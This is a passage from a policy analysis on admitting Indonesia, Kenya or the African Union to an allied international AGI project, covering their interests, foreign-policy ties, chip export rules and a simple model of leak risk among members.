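Indonesia would bring more people than Brazil and different resources. It mines about 60 per cent of the world's nickel, but most nickel goes into stainless steel and batteries. A shortage would not stop anyone from training an AI, so nickel does not give Indonesia the kind of control over a supply chain that earned the Netherlands a founding seat in Forethought's plan. Indonesia is also a major exporter of tin, which is more relevant to AI because manufacturers use it in the solder that joins chips to circuit boards, though other countries produce it too.

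Indonesia's computing industry is small for a country of 288 million people. Coordinating Minister for Economic Affairs Airlangga Hartarto said in December 2025 that the country had at least 25 AI start-ups (The Star, *Indonesia seeks stronger cooperation with China in AI industry*, 2025). Developers have been building data centres on Batam, an island about 20 kilometres from Singapore, where land and spare power are scarce. The Malaysian state of Johor has so far attracted much more of this business. Coal provides more than 60 per cent of Indonesia's electricity, so the country could not offer the founders clean power on Brazil's scale.

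Indonesia's government wants to move faster on AI. In August 2025, its communications ministry published a draft roadmap that aimed to train 100,000 AI specialists a year and proposed a sovereign AI fund for 2027 to 2029. The draft didn't specify the fund's size, but the state investment fund Danantara would largely manage it. Danantara began in 2025 with $20 billion. A $10 billion board seat in an AGI project would use half of that, so Indonesia could buy this influence only by giving up a lot of investment at home.

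Indonesian ministers talk less about sovereignty than Brazilian ministers do and more about catching up. In ANTARA's *Indonesia joins WAICO as founding member to boost AI development* (2026), Airlangga said that the benefit of WAICO was keeping Indonesia from falling behind, and that AI should not be "monopolized by any single power". According to RRI's *At WAICO Founding States, Indonesia* (2026), Airlangga told the founders' meeting two days after the signing that the country did not want to be a mere consumer, and cited its partnership with the British chip designer Arm. Airlangga also mentioned a projected 235 million internet users and offered Indonesia's "strategic resources" to WAICO.

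ANTARA reports that President Prabowo Subianto gave the instruction to join WAICO at a cabinet meeting on 13 July, three days before the signing. Diplomats had presumably prepared the decision earlier, but it doesn't look like the outcome of a long national debate. Indonesian officials emphasized that the country was joining as a founder. RRI's *Indonesia Joins WAICO as Founder to Shape Global AI Governance* (2026) presents early access to policymaking as one of the benefits. An AGI project that closed its list of founders before approaching Indonesia would lose an easy way to make its offer attractive.

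### "Free and active"

Indonesia has described its foreign policy as "free and active" since Vice-President Mohammad Hatta set out the idea in 1948. "Free" means the country joins no great power's bloc, and "active" means it takes part in world affairs instead of staying neutral on everything. A 1999 law on foreign relations makes this official policy.

An episode from the 1950s shows where the doctrine sets limits. Indonesia's cabinet fell in early 1952 after it became known that the foreign minister had secretly accepted American aid under a law that required recipients to contribute to the defence of the "free world". The next government negotiated economic and technical aid without the military commitment. Indonesia was a new state then and its politics have changed greatly, but an AGI treaty could cause a similar quarrel. Indonesians might welcome the chips but object to a promise to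 help the allies keep ahead of China.

The doctrine now allows Indonesia to join many groups. The country joined BRICS in January 2025 and has been negotiating since 2024 to join the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich democracies. VOI reports that Indonesia's foreign minister invoked the "spirit of Bandung", a reference to the 1955 conference of Asian and African states, at a summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security grouping that includes China and Russia. A few months later, in January 2026, Prabowo joined the Board of Peace, which President Trump created to oversee Gaza.

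Indonesia's application to join the OECD gives the allies some influence, because all nine of Forethought's proposed founders are members and each can block a new one. Indonesia has agreed to have its laws reviewed against standards that these countries largely wrote, which suggests that it doesn't object to Western rules as such when it expects investment in return. But the founders would be unwise to make OECD entry depend on joining an AGI project, because that pressure would make Indonesia's consent less meaningful.

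### Chinese factories and American agreements

Chinese companies control about three-quarters of Indonesia's nickel refining. They moved in after Indonesia banned exports of raw ore in 2020, which forced buyers to process it in the country. China is also Indonesia's largest trading partner. American technology companies have a smaller presence, although Microsoft promised in 2024 to invest $1.7 billion in cloud and AI services there.

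Indonesia has stayed out of Pax Silica but signed a trade agreement with the United States in February 2026 that includes provisions on critical minerals. Simanjuntak, an analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, thinks most of Southeast Asia considers such agreements the better option, because they bring much of the same investment and market access without requiring countries to align publicly with Washington. On this view, a government will join an American-led group only if it gets a benefit that a bilateral deal can't provide. For the Philippines, that benefit was a dedicated industrial zone. An AGI project could offer Indonesia early access to frontier models, which no ordinary trade agreement would guarantee.

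The value of that access depends on whether it lasts. In June 2026 the US government suddenly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Until then, the risk of a provider cutting off access had been hypothetical. The restriction covered India even though it had joined Pax Silica four months earlier. The US later reversed the decision, but India asked for reassurance that it would not happen again, and European leaders cited the restriction to argue for relying less on American AI.

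Indonesia's ties with China would also worry the allies. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that a Shanghai company was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced chips in an Indonesian data centre, apparently without breaking any American rule. The founders would want to prevent such arrangements if they sold Indonesia more chips, but Indonesia would want to keep its Chinese customers. Inspectors could check who was using the chips, which would be less intrusive than forbidding Chinese investment.

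### Who in Indonesia would object

Opposition in Indonesia to an allied project would probably come from several groups. Nationalists defend the country's ban on ore exports and were suspicious when the White House announced in July 2025 that Indonesia would lift restrictions on selling critical minerals to the United States. Indonesian ministers replied that this applied only to processed minerals. Privacy campaigners criticised a passage in the same announcement about transferring personal data to the United States.

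Indonesian Muslim organisations might object if Israel were also involved. Indonesia does not recognise Israel, and many Indonesians feel strongly about the Palestinians. Israel is not a founder in Forethought's plan, but it is in the inner circle of Pax Silica, so the US government might want to include it. Israel's involvement would not necessarily keep Indonesia out, since Prabowo joined the Board of Peace even though Israel was to be a member. But it would make the project less popular in Indonesia, whose approval the founders would be seeking.

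Indonesian democrats also have reason to worry that giving their government powerful AI could strengthen the state against its critics. A 2025 law allowed serving military officers to hold posts in more civilian institutions, and students protested against it. The project's founders could attach conditions on surveillance, but Indonesia might see them as foreign interference, and WAICO imposes none.

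### Whom Indonesia would speak for

Indonesia has about 40 per cent of Southeast Asia's people, and Jakarta hosts the secretariat of ASEAN, the region's main organisation. Argentina and Mexico have joined an organised campaign against giving Brazil a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, but Indonesia's neighbours have no similar campaign against it. That may be because Indonesia has campaigned less for a seat than Brazil has.

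Indonesia would mostly represent itself rather than ASEAN as a whole. Simanjuntak considers whether ASEAN members could bargain together over AI and minerals, perhaps using a regional agreement on digital trade, and judges this unlikely. Indonesia and the Philippines hold most of the minerals, so they have the most leverage and the strongest reason to make their own deals. An Indonesian seat would therefore do little for Laos or Cambodia unless the treaty required Indonesia to consult them.

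Indonesia could have wider appeal among Muslims, since it has roughly 250 million Muslims and none of the nine proposed founders has a Muslim majority. People in Egypt or Bangladesh might be glad to see a large Muslim country included, though no survey has tested this. Pakistan would have much less reason to object to Indonesia than to India.

### An offer to Indonesia

Indonesia's other choices again suggest that it would be most likely to accept associate status. A workable version would include chips and training, early access to models, a place in discussions of safety standards, and notice before any change in access. It would also let Indonesia remain in WAICO and BRICS. These terms would suit a government that likes to join international groups and seems to care more about catching up than about voting rights. Indonesia would find associate status easier to accept if a rich country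 such as Singapore also had it.

Indonesia would also welcome benefits alone, but they would give Prabowo less to present as an achievement. A founding seat would be riskier because Indonesia would have to keep secrets from China and perhaps help decide on military uses of AGI, which would be hard to reconcile with its policy of joining no bloc. This conflict is the strongest reason Indonesia might refuse, and it would also apply to associate status if the founders presented the project as a way to defeat China. The founders could make the offer more acceptable by not naming a rival in the treaty.

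### Acceptance and its price

If a seat raised approval by 4 percentage points, as temporary Security Council seats did, Indonesia's would win over about 12 million people and Brazil's about 9 million. A fall in approval of 4 or 5 points in Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam would cancel Indonesia's gain, so that gain is about as fragile as Brazil's. But Brazil's neighbours, unlike Indonesia's, have shown that they object to its promotion. Associate status might have a smaller effect than a real seat, which would reduce Indonesia's figure.

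Brazil's consent would probably count for more with other governments than Indonesia's. Brazilian diplomats have led campaigns on behalf of developing countries for decades, and Brazil's dispute with Washington would make it hard to dismiss as an American client. Indonesia joins so many organisations that other governments would learn little about the project's merits from its membership. But a Brazilian refusal would probably also do more harm, because Lula could explain to the G77 why the terms were unacceptable, and many members would listen.

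Including Brazil would require concessions mainly from the United States, which would have to settle or suspend its trade dispute with Brazil and stop using tariffs to change Brazilian rules on platforms and payments. The other eight founders have no such dispute with Brazil, and some of them regulate American platforms themselves, so they might support its entry. That could make Brazil less attractive to the United States, which might see it as another vote for European-style rules.

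Including Indonesia would take less political capital than including Brazil, but more supervision. The allies would have to tolerate its membership of WAICO and its Chinese-owned refineries, check who used its chips, and accept some risk of leaks. As an associate, Indonesia would have no vote on pausing or releasing a model, so it could not slow those decisions as Brazil could as a founder. Brazil's public and legislators seem fairly favourable to regulating AI, so it might vote cautiously, whereas Indonesia's slogan in Geneva, "capacity before compliance", suggests less patience with restrictions.

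For now, offering Indonesia associate status and Brazil generous benefits would be a better use of the founders' money. They could also keep a founding place open for Brazil until a fixed date and publish in advance the terms it would have to accept. Brazil could then join without reopening the treaty if its relations with Washington improved.

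## Kenya and the African Union's terms for joining

African governments have agreed on written aims for AI, so their likely terms for joining an allied AGI project are easier to work out than those of most developing regions. Deciding who should join is harder, since the founders could admit one state, such as Kenya, or the African Union (AU), which represents 55 states.

### The Continental AI Strategy

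In 2019, African communications ministers asked for a working group to develop a common African position on AI. They approved the outline of a strategy in November 2023, and the AU Commission held online consultations in April 2024. Ministers unanimously endorsed the full text that June, according to the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024). The AU's Executive Council adopted it in Accra in July.

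The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) covers 2025 to 2030. Its main aim is to use AI for development, above all in farming, health and education. The AU also wants to limit the risks of AI, attract investment, cooperate with other regions, and build up the necessary electricity, computing capacity, data and skills. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, is for writing national strategies and raising money. After a review in 2027, the core projects start in 2028, and the founders of an AGI project could easily have written their treaty by then.

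The strategy has no overall budget. The AU wants African governments and companies to provide most of the money, so that Africans control the results, but it also plans to ask foreign governments, companies and charities to contribute to a regional fund. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the strategy as non-binding guidance that could lead to a binding agreement later. The AU leaves the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying it out to member states.

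The AU notes that a handful of companies have access to most of the information about Africans. It wants governments to protect personal data, but also to open up public data and share it across African borders, because developers need it to train AI. The AU also wants its Commission to hold workshops before major international meetings so that African states can agree on a position, and to train diplomats to defend it.

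Two of its proposals are directly relevant to AGI. One is for an independent African ethics board to review plans for large new AI systems that could significantly affect African societies, which would certainly include AGI. The other is for the Commission to lead Africa's part in debates about "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The AU's human rights commission had already called on states in 2021 to keep AI under human control. These are weak evidence that an African member would vote to slow down, because most of the risks in the strategy are more familiar, such as bias, job losses and disinformation.

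### How little of the AI industry is in Africa

Africa has about 18 per cent of the world's people, but in 2023 it had 1.8 per cent of the world's 5,364 large data centres, or roughly 97, according to figures the AU cites. The data centre figure covers facilities of every kind rather than AI chips, so Africa's share of AI computing capacity is probably even lower, as Uganda's minister said in Geneva.

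The AU gives no overall figure for research, but concedes that African work does not appear in patents or in the citations of leading AI journals. Okolo and Raji report that China holds 69.7 per cent of AI patents and the United States 14.2 per cent, which leaves about 16 per cent for all other countries combined. In 2020, African programmers made about 2.3 per cent of the contributions to GitHub, a website for sharing code. Africans made up 4 per cent of the world's AI workforce in April 2025, according to allAfrica.

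African states therefore have very little computing capacity or research to withhold from an AGI project. Their clean energy, minerals, data, workers and consent give them more bargaining power.

### Progress since Kigali

In April 2025, 52 African states signed a declaration on AI at a summit in Kigali, along with the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance of governments and companies. The text reproduced in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does not list the Democratic Republic of Congo or Tanzania as signatories. The signatories promised "sovereign" computing capacity in every region of the continent, open African datasets and models, an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI, and a $60 billion fund.

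The fund does not appear to have raised any money so far. Several smaller schemes have appeared instead. The African Development Bank and the UN's development agency, UNDP (2026), aim to bring together $1 billion a year for ten years, starting with five countries. The bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, has proposed a separate $10 billion fund (Whitehead 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). Morocco plans a $256 million fund to develop AI at home instead of importing it (Whitehead 2026, *Morocco Plans $256m Fund for AI Startups*). Shikoh Gitau, who runs the Kenyan technology company Qhala, called Africa's AI sector "fragmented and underfunded" when the declaration came out (Owili, *African countries agree on $60B AI development fund*), and this still seems right.

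African countries have made more progress on written policy. Okolo and Raji counted 13 with a national AI strategy or a draft policy by July 2025, and more have followed. Gabon was finalising its strategy in November 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*).

The signatories in Kigali also endorsed an Africa AI Council. It answers to Smart Africa's steering committee, which the AU Commission co-chairs with the UN's telecommunications agency. The founders of an AGI project might therefore find two bodies claiming to speak for Africa on AI.

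### Stated and inferred terms

The table's middle column lists aims that African governments have adopted in the strategy or the Kigali declaration. The last column is inference, since neither text covers an AGI project.

| Subject | Stated aim | Likely term for an AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Regional data centres under African control, affordable for universities and start-ups | Chips on African soil that the founders cannot switch off |
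| Data | Privacy, open datasets and a fair share of the benefits | No export of personal data without consent, and something in return for other data |
| African languages | More language data, and AI that respects African cultures | Tests in the main African languages before a model's release there |
| Training and jobs | AI education at all levels, more doctoral places, "Africa-first" buying | A minimum share of posts and contracts |
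| A voice in rules | Common positions and African ethical review of large systems | A part in safety testing, and a duty on the founders to answer objections |

The inferences about computing capacity and data are the safest, because governments have stressed both repeatedly. The inference in the last row is the least certain, because African governments have asked for a voice in rules but have not said whether they would accept one without a vote.

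Some of these aims are more flexible than they sound. In March 2026 Smart Africa agreed to test "sovereign" AI in five countries using a system from MeetKai, an American company, according to We Are Tech Africa. So AI from a foreign supplier can evidently count as sovereign, provided that the equipment and the decisions stay in African hands. "Africa-first" buying could cause more trouble if the project wanted to sell its AI directly to African hospitals, but the project could avoid most of this by letting African companies build the applications.

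Cloud access would be a poor substitute for local machines because, as the AU points out, slow connections and rules on data sovereignty already make it hard for African researchers to use computers abroad. Local machines need not cost much by the standards of an AGI project. The founders could match the development bank's $1 billion a year for a decade with $10 billion, or 1 per cent of the cost of a $1 trillion project.

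### Extraction or early entry

Some African scholars would distrust even a generous offer. Okolo and Raji repeat the charge of technological colonialism. They argue that poorer countries have to adopt AI that foreign companies designed for other places and trained on other people's data, and that those companies then crowd out local ones. On this view, free access to an American model could make the problem worse, because African companies would struggle to compete with it. Okolo and Raji also doubt that European-style rules suit countries with different economies and less capacity to enforce them.

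Many African officials would rather join early and bargain. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda said in Kigali that Africa must be "an active player" and not just a market (Ochieng 2025, *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa*). Ethiopia's technology ministry presented the country's founding membership of WAICO as a sign of its commitment to international cooperation (Xinhua 2026, *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership*). One reason to move early, according to Spiniello (2026) in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, is that the AU can use its strategy to coordinate positions before negotiations reach their final stages. Otherwise its members may take part while others control the agenda and the infrastructure.

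The two sides disagree more about whether African governments can change the terms of a partnership than about partnership itself. Okolo and Raji, too, want meaningful participation, along with a redistribution of resources. Inviting African governments to sign a finished treaty would confirm Okolo and Raji's suspicions. The project would be much harder to dismiss as extraction if those governments were invited to help draft the treaty.

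### Kenya between Washington and Beijing

Kenya is probably the easiest African state for the founders to approach. In March 2025 it launched a national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030, built around infrastructure, data and research, and it wants to lead the region in developing AI for local needs. In November 2024 it became the only African member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reports. Six of Forethought's nine proposed founders also joined, and the European Union represented Germany and the Netherlands, leaving only New Zealand out. Kenyan officials have therefore already discussed safety testing with most of the governments that would run the project.

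Kenya has close security ties to the United States, which in 2024 made it the first major non-NATO ally in sub-Saharan Africa. This status makes it easier for Kenya to obtain American military equipment but does not commit the United States to defend it. American troops also use a Kenyan base at Manda Bay, near Somalia.

In the same year, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion investment in Kenya, including a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria. They hoped to expand it eventually to one gigawatt, roughly two-fifths of Kenya's peak electricity demand. A Kenyan government that hosted part of an AGI project would have to explain to people with frequent power cuts why the project's computers got electricity first.

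Huawei supplied a large part of Kenya's national fibre-optic network and the government's data centre at Konza, with the help of Chinese loans. Kenya joined the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in September 2024, according to *Kenya joins Asian bank rivaling IMF, World Bank* (Kibii, 2024). It very likely signed the WAICO treaty too, since SESEC and ITEdgeNews both list it as a signatory, though this evidence does not come from a Kenyan government document.

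Some American politicians already objected to these ties. In 2025 Senator Jim Risch, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, proposed a review of Kenya's status as an ally, partly because of its relations with China. Joining WAICO has probably strengthened such objections. If Congress had to approve Kenya's membership of an AGI project, legislators would probably raise the Huawei equipment at Konza in the first hearing.

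Kenya has partners besides the two great powers. In February 2026 it agreed with Italy and India to develop AI for farming, health and education, starting with 15 pilot projects and growing to 100. New Kerala's *Italy-India-Kenya AI Pact to Drive Inclusive Innovation Across Africa* (2026) reports that the three countries stressed joint development and data sovereignty. Both are close to the AU's aims, so Kenya can evidently get other governments to accept such terms, at least in a small agreement.

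### Data workers and Kenyan courts

Kenyans have already done some of the most unpleasant work in AI. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Nairobi had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI make ChatGPT safer. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, paid them about $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax. Facebook moderators in Nairobi, many of whom also worked for Sama, sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over dismissals, working conditions and psychological harm. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over a foreign company, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in September 2024 and let the cases go ahead.

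Workers might have no such remedy against an AGI project. States usually give international organisations immunity from lawsuits in their courts, as Kenya does for the UN's offices in Nairobi. A Kenyan government that wanted to protect data workers should therefore insist that the project's contractors obey Kenyan labour law and that the project waive its immunity in disputes over pay and injury. These terms would place little burden on the founders and would address the complaint about extraction more directly than a scholarship programme.

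Kenyan judges have also intervened over data. In December 2025 Kenya and the United States signed a five-year health agreement worth about $2.5 billion, most of it American money. Within days, the High Court suspended the sharing of health data under the agreement after a consumer group challenged it on privacy grounds. So the president's signature may not be enough to give an AGI project access to medical records. This is inconvenient for the founders, but it also makes Kenya's consent more meaningful, because courts and campaigners can contest what the government agrees to.

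Public opinion could also make joining difficult. In June 2024 protesters stormed Kenya's parliament over tax increases that many of them blamed on the IMF. The next general election is in August 2027, and an opposition candidate could easily present an AGI treaty as another set of terms from Washington.

### One state or the Union

The East African Community, a bloc of eight states including Kenya, is an option between Kenya alone and the African Union. Its ministers are considering a draft regional AI strategy, according to *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026). The table compares the three options, with equity figures calculated from rounded populations using Forethought's rule for countries in good standing.

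| | Kenya | East African Community | African Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 1 | 8 | 55 |
| Population | 53 million | About 350 million | About 1.5 billion |
| Reserved equity | 0.06% | About 0.45% | About 2.5% |
| Power to bind | Itself | Its members, on some subjects | Only states that ratify |
| Main weakness | No mandate from other Africans | Conflict between Congo and Rwanda | Slow decisions and poor secrecy |

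Kenya could sign a treaty, ratify it through parliament, and put guards and inspectors around a data centre, but it could not claim to speak for Nigeria. The AU could claim to do so with some justification, since ministers endorsed its strategy unanimously, but it could not promise that Nigeria would obey the training limit. The AU is also slow to create binding rules. Its convention on cybersecurity and data protection was adopted in 2014 and did not come into force until June 2023.

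The AU would also struggle to keep secrets. In 2018 Le Monde reported that computers at its headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China had paid for and built, had sent their data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it. Reuters reported in 2023 that Chinese hackers had spent years breaking into Kenya's ministries, which China also denied. Kenya would still be safer than the AU, because the founders could help one government protect one building much more easily than they could screen officials from 55 governments.

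African governments have chosen partners without waiting for the AU. WAICO's African members joined it separately. Tanzania, for example, signed through its own ambassador, according to Fudan University. African states can therefore share a position on what AI should do for Africa and still choose very different partners.

The best arrangement would probably be for the AU to negotiate the benefits and for one elected African state to hold the seat. The project would distribute the benefits to every African state by a published formula, so that no other state depended on Kenya's generosity. The state holding the seat would see the confidential safety results and consult the AU on its general position without passing on technical secrets. Kenya would be a strong candidate for the first term.

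The election is the weak point, since the AU has had difficulty choosing candidates for the UN Security Council. The 2027 review of the AI strategy would be a good time to agree on the procedure and the mandate, before anyone has made an offer to a particular state.

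## The security cost of a wider circle

An African state that held an elected seat would see confidential safety results, and its officials might leak them. Forethought lists weaker information security among the drawbacks of an international project, because more governments would take part. Its draft treaty also requires that nobody be able to steal the models, even with a state-level cyberattack. How much a new member would weaken security depends on what it could leak.

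### What could leak

Model weights would be the worst loss, because the project could never take back a stolen copy. A thief would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than the project needed to train it.

Training methods include the code, the choice of data and many small discoveries about what works. A rival with enough chips could use them to build its own model. Researchers know these methods, so the risk of a leak depends more on who works for the developer than on which governments sign the treaty. For example, an Indian engineer at an American AI company already knows far more about training than India's delegate to the project would.

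A banned user can get chips through smugglers, or rent them over the internet from a data centre that imported them legally.

Plans and deliberations include training schedules, test results and what governments tell each other before a vote. This information goes out of date, but a rival that knew the project was about to pause could use the time to catch up.

The table shows what each kind of member would probably have, assuming that the developer keeps its training methods to its own staff.

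| Position | Weights | Training methods | Frontier chips | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder with a data centre | Yes, while a model runs there | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Founder without one | An encrypted part | No | Any it buys | Yes |
| Later member with a board seat | No | No | Any it buys | Mostly |
| Associate without a vote | No | No | Any it buys | A little |
| Non-member in good standing | No, only the AI's answers | No | No | No |

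### A simple model of leaks

Suppose n members have access, and each has the same yearly chance p of a serious leak, independent of the others. Each member avoids a leak with probability 1 − p, so all n avoid one with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each member's yearly risk is 1 per cent, the group's yearly risk is about 9 per cent with Forethought's nine founding countries, 12 per cent with thirteen members (the nine plus India, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya) and 33 per cent with forty. Over five years, the group's risk is 36 per cent with nine members and 48 per cent with thirteen. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure.

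The first problem is the assumption that all members carry equal risk. If one of the original nine were careless enough to have a 10 per cent risk, the yearly total would rise from 9 to 17 per cent, a much larger increase than four new members at 1 per cent each would cause. The founders should therefore worry more about the worst-protected member than about the number of members.

The risks are not independent either. If every member used the same software, a single flaw could expose them all, and a thief who failed against one would probably fail against the rest. In the extreme case, forty members together would have the same 1 per cent risk as one. An attacker may also choose the easiest target, in which case a new member with better security than the existing ones would add very little risk.

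Most importantly, n should count only the members with access to the secret that might be stolen or leaked. Kenya would not have the model weights, so no one could steal them from it. Its delegate might learn something useful to a thief, such as who guards a data centre, but otherwise its membership would add almost nothing to the risk of weight theft. It would increase the risk of leaked plans, which is a less serious loss.

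### What BRICS and the SCO require

India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa belong to BRICS with China and Russia, and India also belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO). An American senator might reasonably ask whether these ties would oblige the four countries to pass on what they learned from the project.

BRICS has no founding treaty. It works by consensus, so any one member can block a declaration, as The Hitavada's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration with consensus* (2026) points out. The declaration its leaders adopted on 12 September 2026 is a political statement without legal force. It opens with a commitment to "sovereign equality" and consensus, as reproduced in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026).

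The BRICS leaders promised closer collaboration on digital technology "based on each country's national priorities and international commitments", according to SAnews' *BRICS to strengthen cooperation in ICTs* (2026). An AGI treaty would be one of those commitments, so India could cite this sentence to refuse a request for secrets. The declaration's call for better information-sharing concerns money laundering and is addressed to bodies such as customs and tax authorities. Zhang's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026) reports that the leaders recognised "immense opportunities" for growth from AI. China will chair BRICS in 2027 and might propose something more ambitious, but India or Brazil could block it.

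The Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO) has a charter, and its members cooperate more closely on security. It lists science and technology among its areas of cooperation, and members can add others by mutual agreement. Its convention against terrorism comes closer to a duty to share intelligence. Under the official English text, national authorities "may" work together, either on request or by offering information, but in a translation hosted by the human rights federation FIDH, they "shall" do so. The SCO's official languages are Russian and Chinese, so neither English version settles the matter. Even the stricter wording covers only terrorism, and applying it to model weights would be a great stretch.

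The Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO) also runs an anti-terrorist centre, now in Tashkent, with officials from the member states. Chinese and Russian officials can get to know Indian ones there, which is a more realistic risk than any treaty duty. India has shown that it can resist pressure within the SCO. In June 2025 its defence minister refused to sign a joint statement that omitted a terrorist attack in Kashmir.

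### Arms, networks and chips

Bilateral ties create more exposure than either organisation does. The table adds South Africa to the four countries discussed so far.

| Country | BRICS | SCO | US licence for advanced chips | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Member | Member | Not by destination | Russian weapons |
| Indonesia | Member | No | Required | Chinese data centre customers |
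| Brazil | Member | No | Required | Chinese mobile network equipment |
| South Africa | Member | No | Not by destination | Naval exercises with Russia and China |
| Kenya | No | No | Not by destination | Huawei-built government data centre |

Russia supplied 36 per cent of India's arms imports from 2020 to 2024, down from 72 per cent a decade earlier, according to SIPRI. India's purchases include the S-400 air defence system. When Turkey, a NATO ally, took delivery of the same system in 2019, the United States expelled it from the F-35 fighter programme, for which Turkish firms made parts. American officials feared that Russia would learn how to detect the aircraft. An S-400 radar gives Russia no access to model weights, and the United States has not sanctioned India for buying the system. But India needs Russian spare parts and advice, which gives Russia some leverage over it.

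Chinese telecoms equipment is mainly a risk to the secrecy of deliberations. A data centre can encrypt everything it sends, but a minister who discusses a vote on an ordinary phone has much less protection. India looks safer by this standard than Germany did, because India left Huawei out of its 5G trials in 2021, while Germany, one of Forethought's proposed founders, relied heavily on the company. In 2024, Germany's mobile companies agreed to remove Chinese parts from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. Brazil let its mobile companies use Huawei equipment but planned a separate network for government.

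The clearest evidence about chips comes from Southeast Asia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Singapore-based company Megaspeed is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country to Malaysia. Megaspeed also rents computing power in the region's data centres to Chinese companies, which American rules had not clearly forbidden. Other alleged smugglers worked from the United States, where prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 over a scheme that used a Florida company to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

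India is not free of such cases. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that a Mumbai drug company had shipped about 1,100 advanced servers to Russia.

### The American chip rule of November 2026

The US responded to these problems with a rule from its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil because of the risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add other countries, and governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls.

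Singapore is on the list even though it was an original signatory of Pax Silica, so being a "trusted partner" did not keep it off. Brazil's inclusion is more surprising, since the best-known cases involve Southeast Asia. Its trade dispute with Washington may have contributed, but there is no proof.

A second control applies to data centres anywhere, including India and Kenya, that supply a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip power, in one data centre or several linked ones. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the Indonesian data centre where a Shanghai company reportedly used 2,300 advanced chips would be well above the threshold.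 Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule conflicts with an AGI treaty in at least two ways. Forethought's plan would let every member buy frontier chips, but Brazil or Indonesia would still need American permission unless Washington changed the rule. The rule also lets exporters sell chips to American-headquartered companies in the five countries without a licence, if they report the sale. So Amazon could equip a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian company could, which would deepen Brazil's dependence on foreign cloud services when it wants to reduce it.

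The law on weights is less settled. Morrison Foerster notes that the agency has removed a separate export category for model weights, which the Biden administration created in January 2025 and nobody ever enforced. The founders may still be unable to share weights freely. The US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, and it would probably classify the weights of a government project. It can share classified information with another state only after deciding that the state will protect it. India and Brazil have signed agreements with the United States on protecting military secrets, which would be a first step toward such a decision.

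### Leaks from allies and companies

Secrets have leaked from close alliances too. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and so did Theodore Hall, an American. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer, sold Russia secrets from a Five Eyes network for more than four years before his arrest in 2012. In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, for posting classified documents in an online chat group. All four men worked for countries that Forethought would make founders.

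These cases show that the risk from the original nine is well above zero, so the founders should not compare a wider project with a perfectly secure one. They don't show that India would be as safe as Canada. The United States has shared far more secrets with Canada than with India, so spies have had more reason to look in Canada.

The most relevant case may be Urenco, a company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up in the early 1970s to enrich uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took Urenco's centrifuge designs home in 1975 and used them for Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan was not a member of Urenco, but that did not protect the designs, because the subcontractor had given Khan access to them.

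Private AI companies have had similar trouble. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and somebody posted them online about a week later. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. An allied project would hire companies like these to build its AI, so it would start with their security weaknesses whichever states joined.

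### Would exclusion be safer?

Excluding a state could increase the risk of theft, because a government with no share in the project has more reason to spy on it, race against it or help a rival. Forethought uses this argument to support offering equity and access to non-members in good standing. In its discussion of bargaining, it imagines that democracies outside an American project could build their own AI and threaten to sell the weights to China.

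In the simple model, a tenth member with access and a 1 per cent risk would add about 0.9 percentage points to the total yearly risk. Admitting India would improve security if it reduced the risk of theft by outsiders, which now includes the risk from India, by roughly more than that. This is plausible for India, which has capable intelligence services and engineers who could use what those services stole, but much less plausible for Kenya, which would probably pose little threat outside the project. Neither country's admission would give China or Russia less reason to spy.

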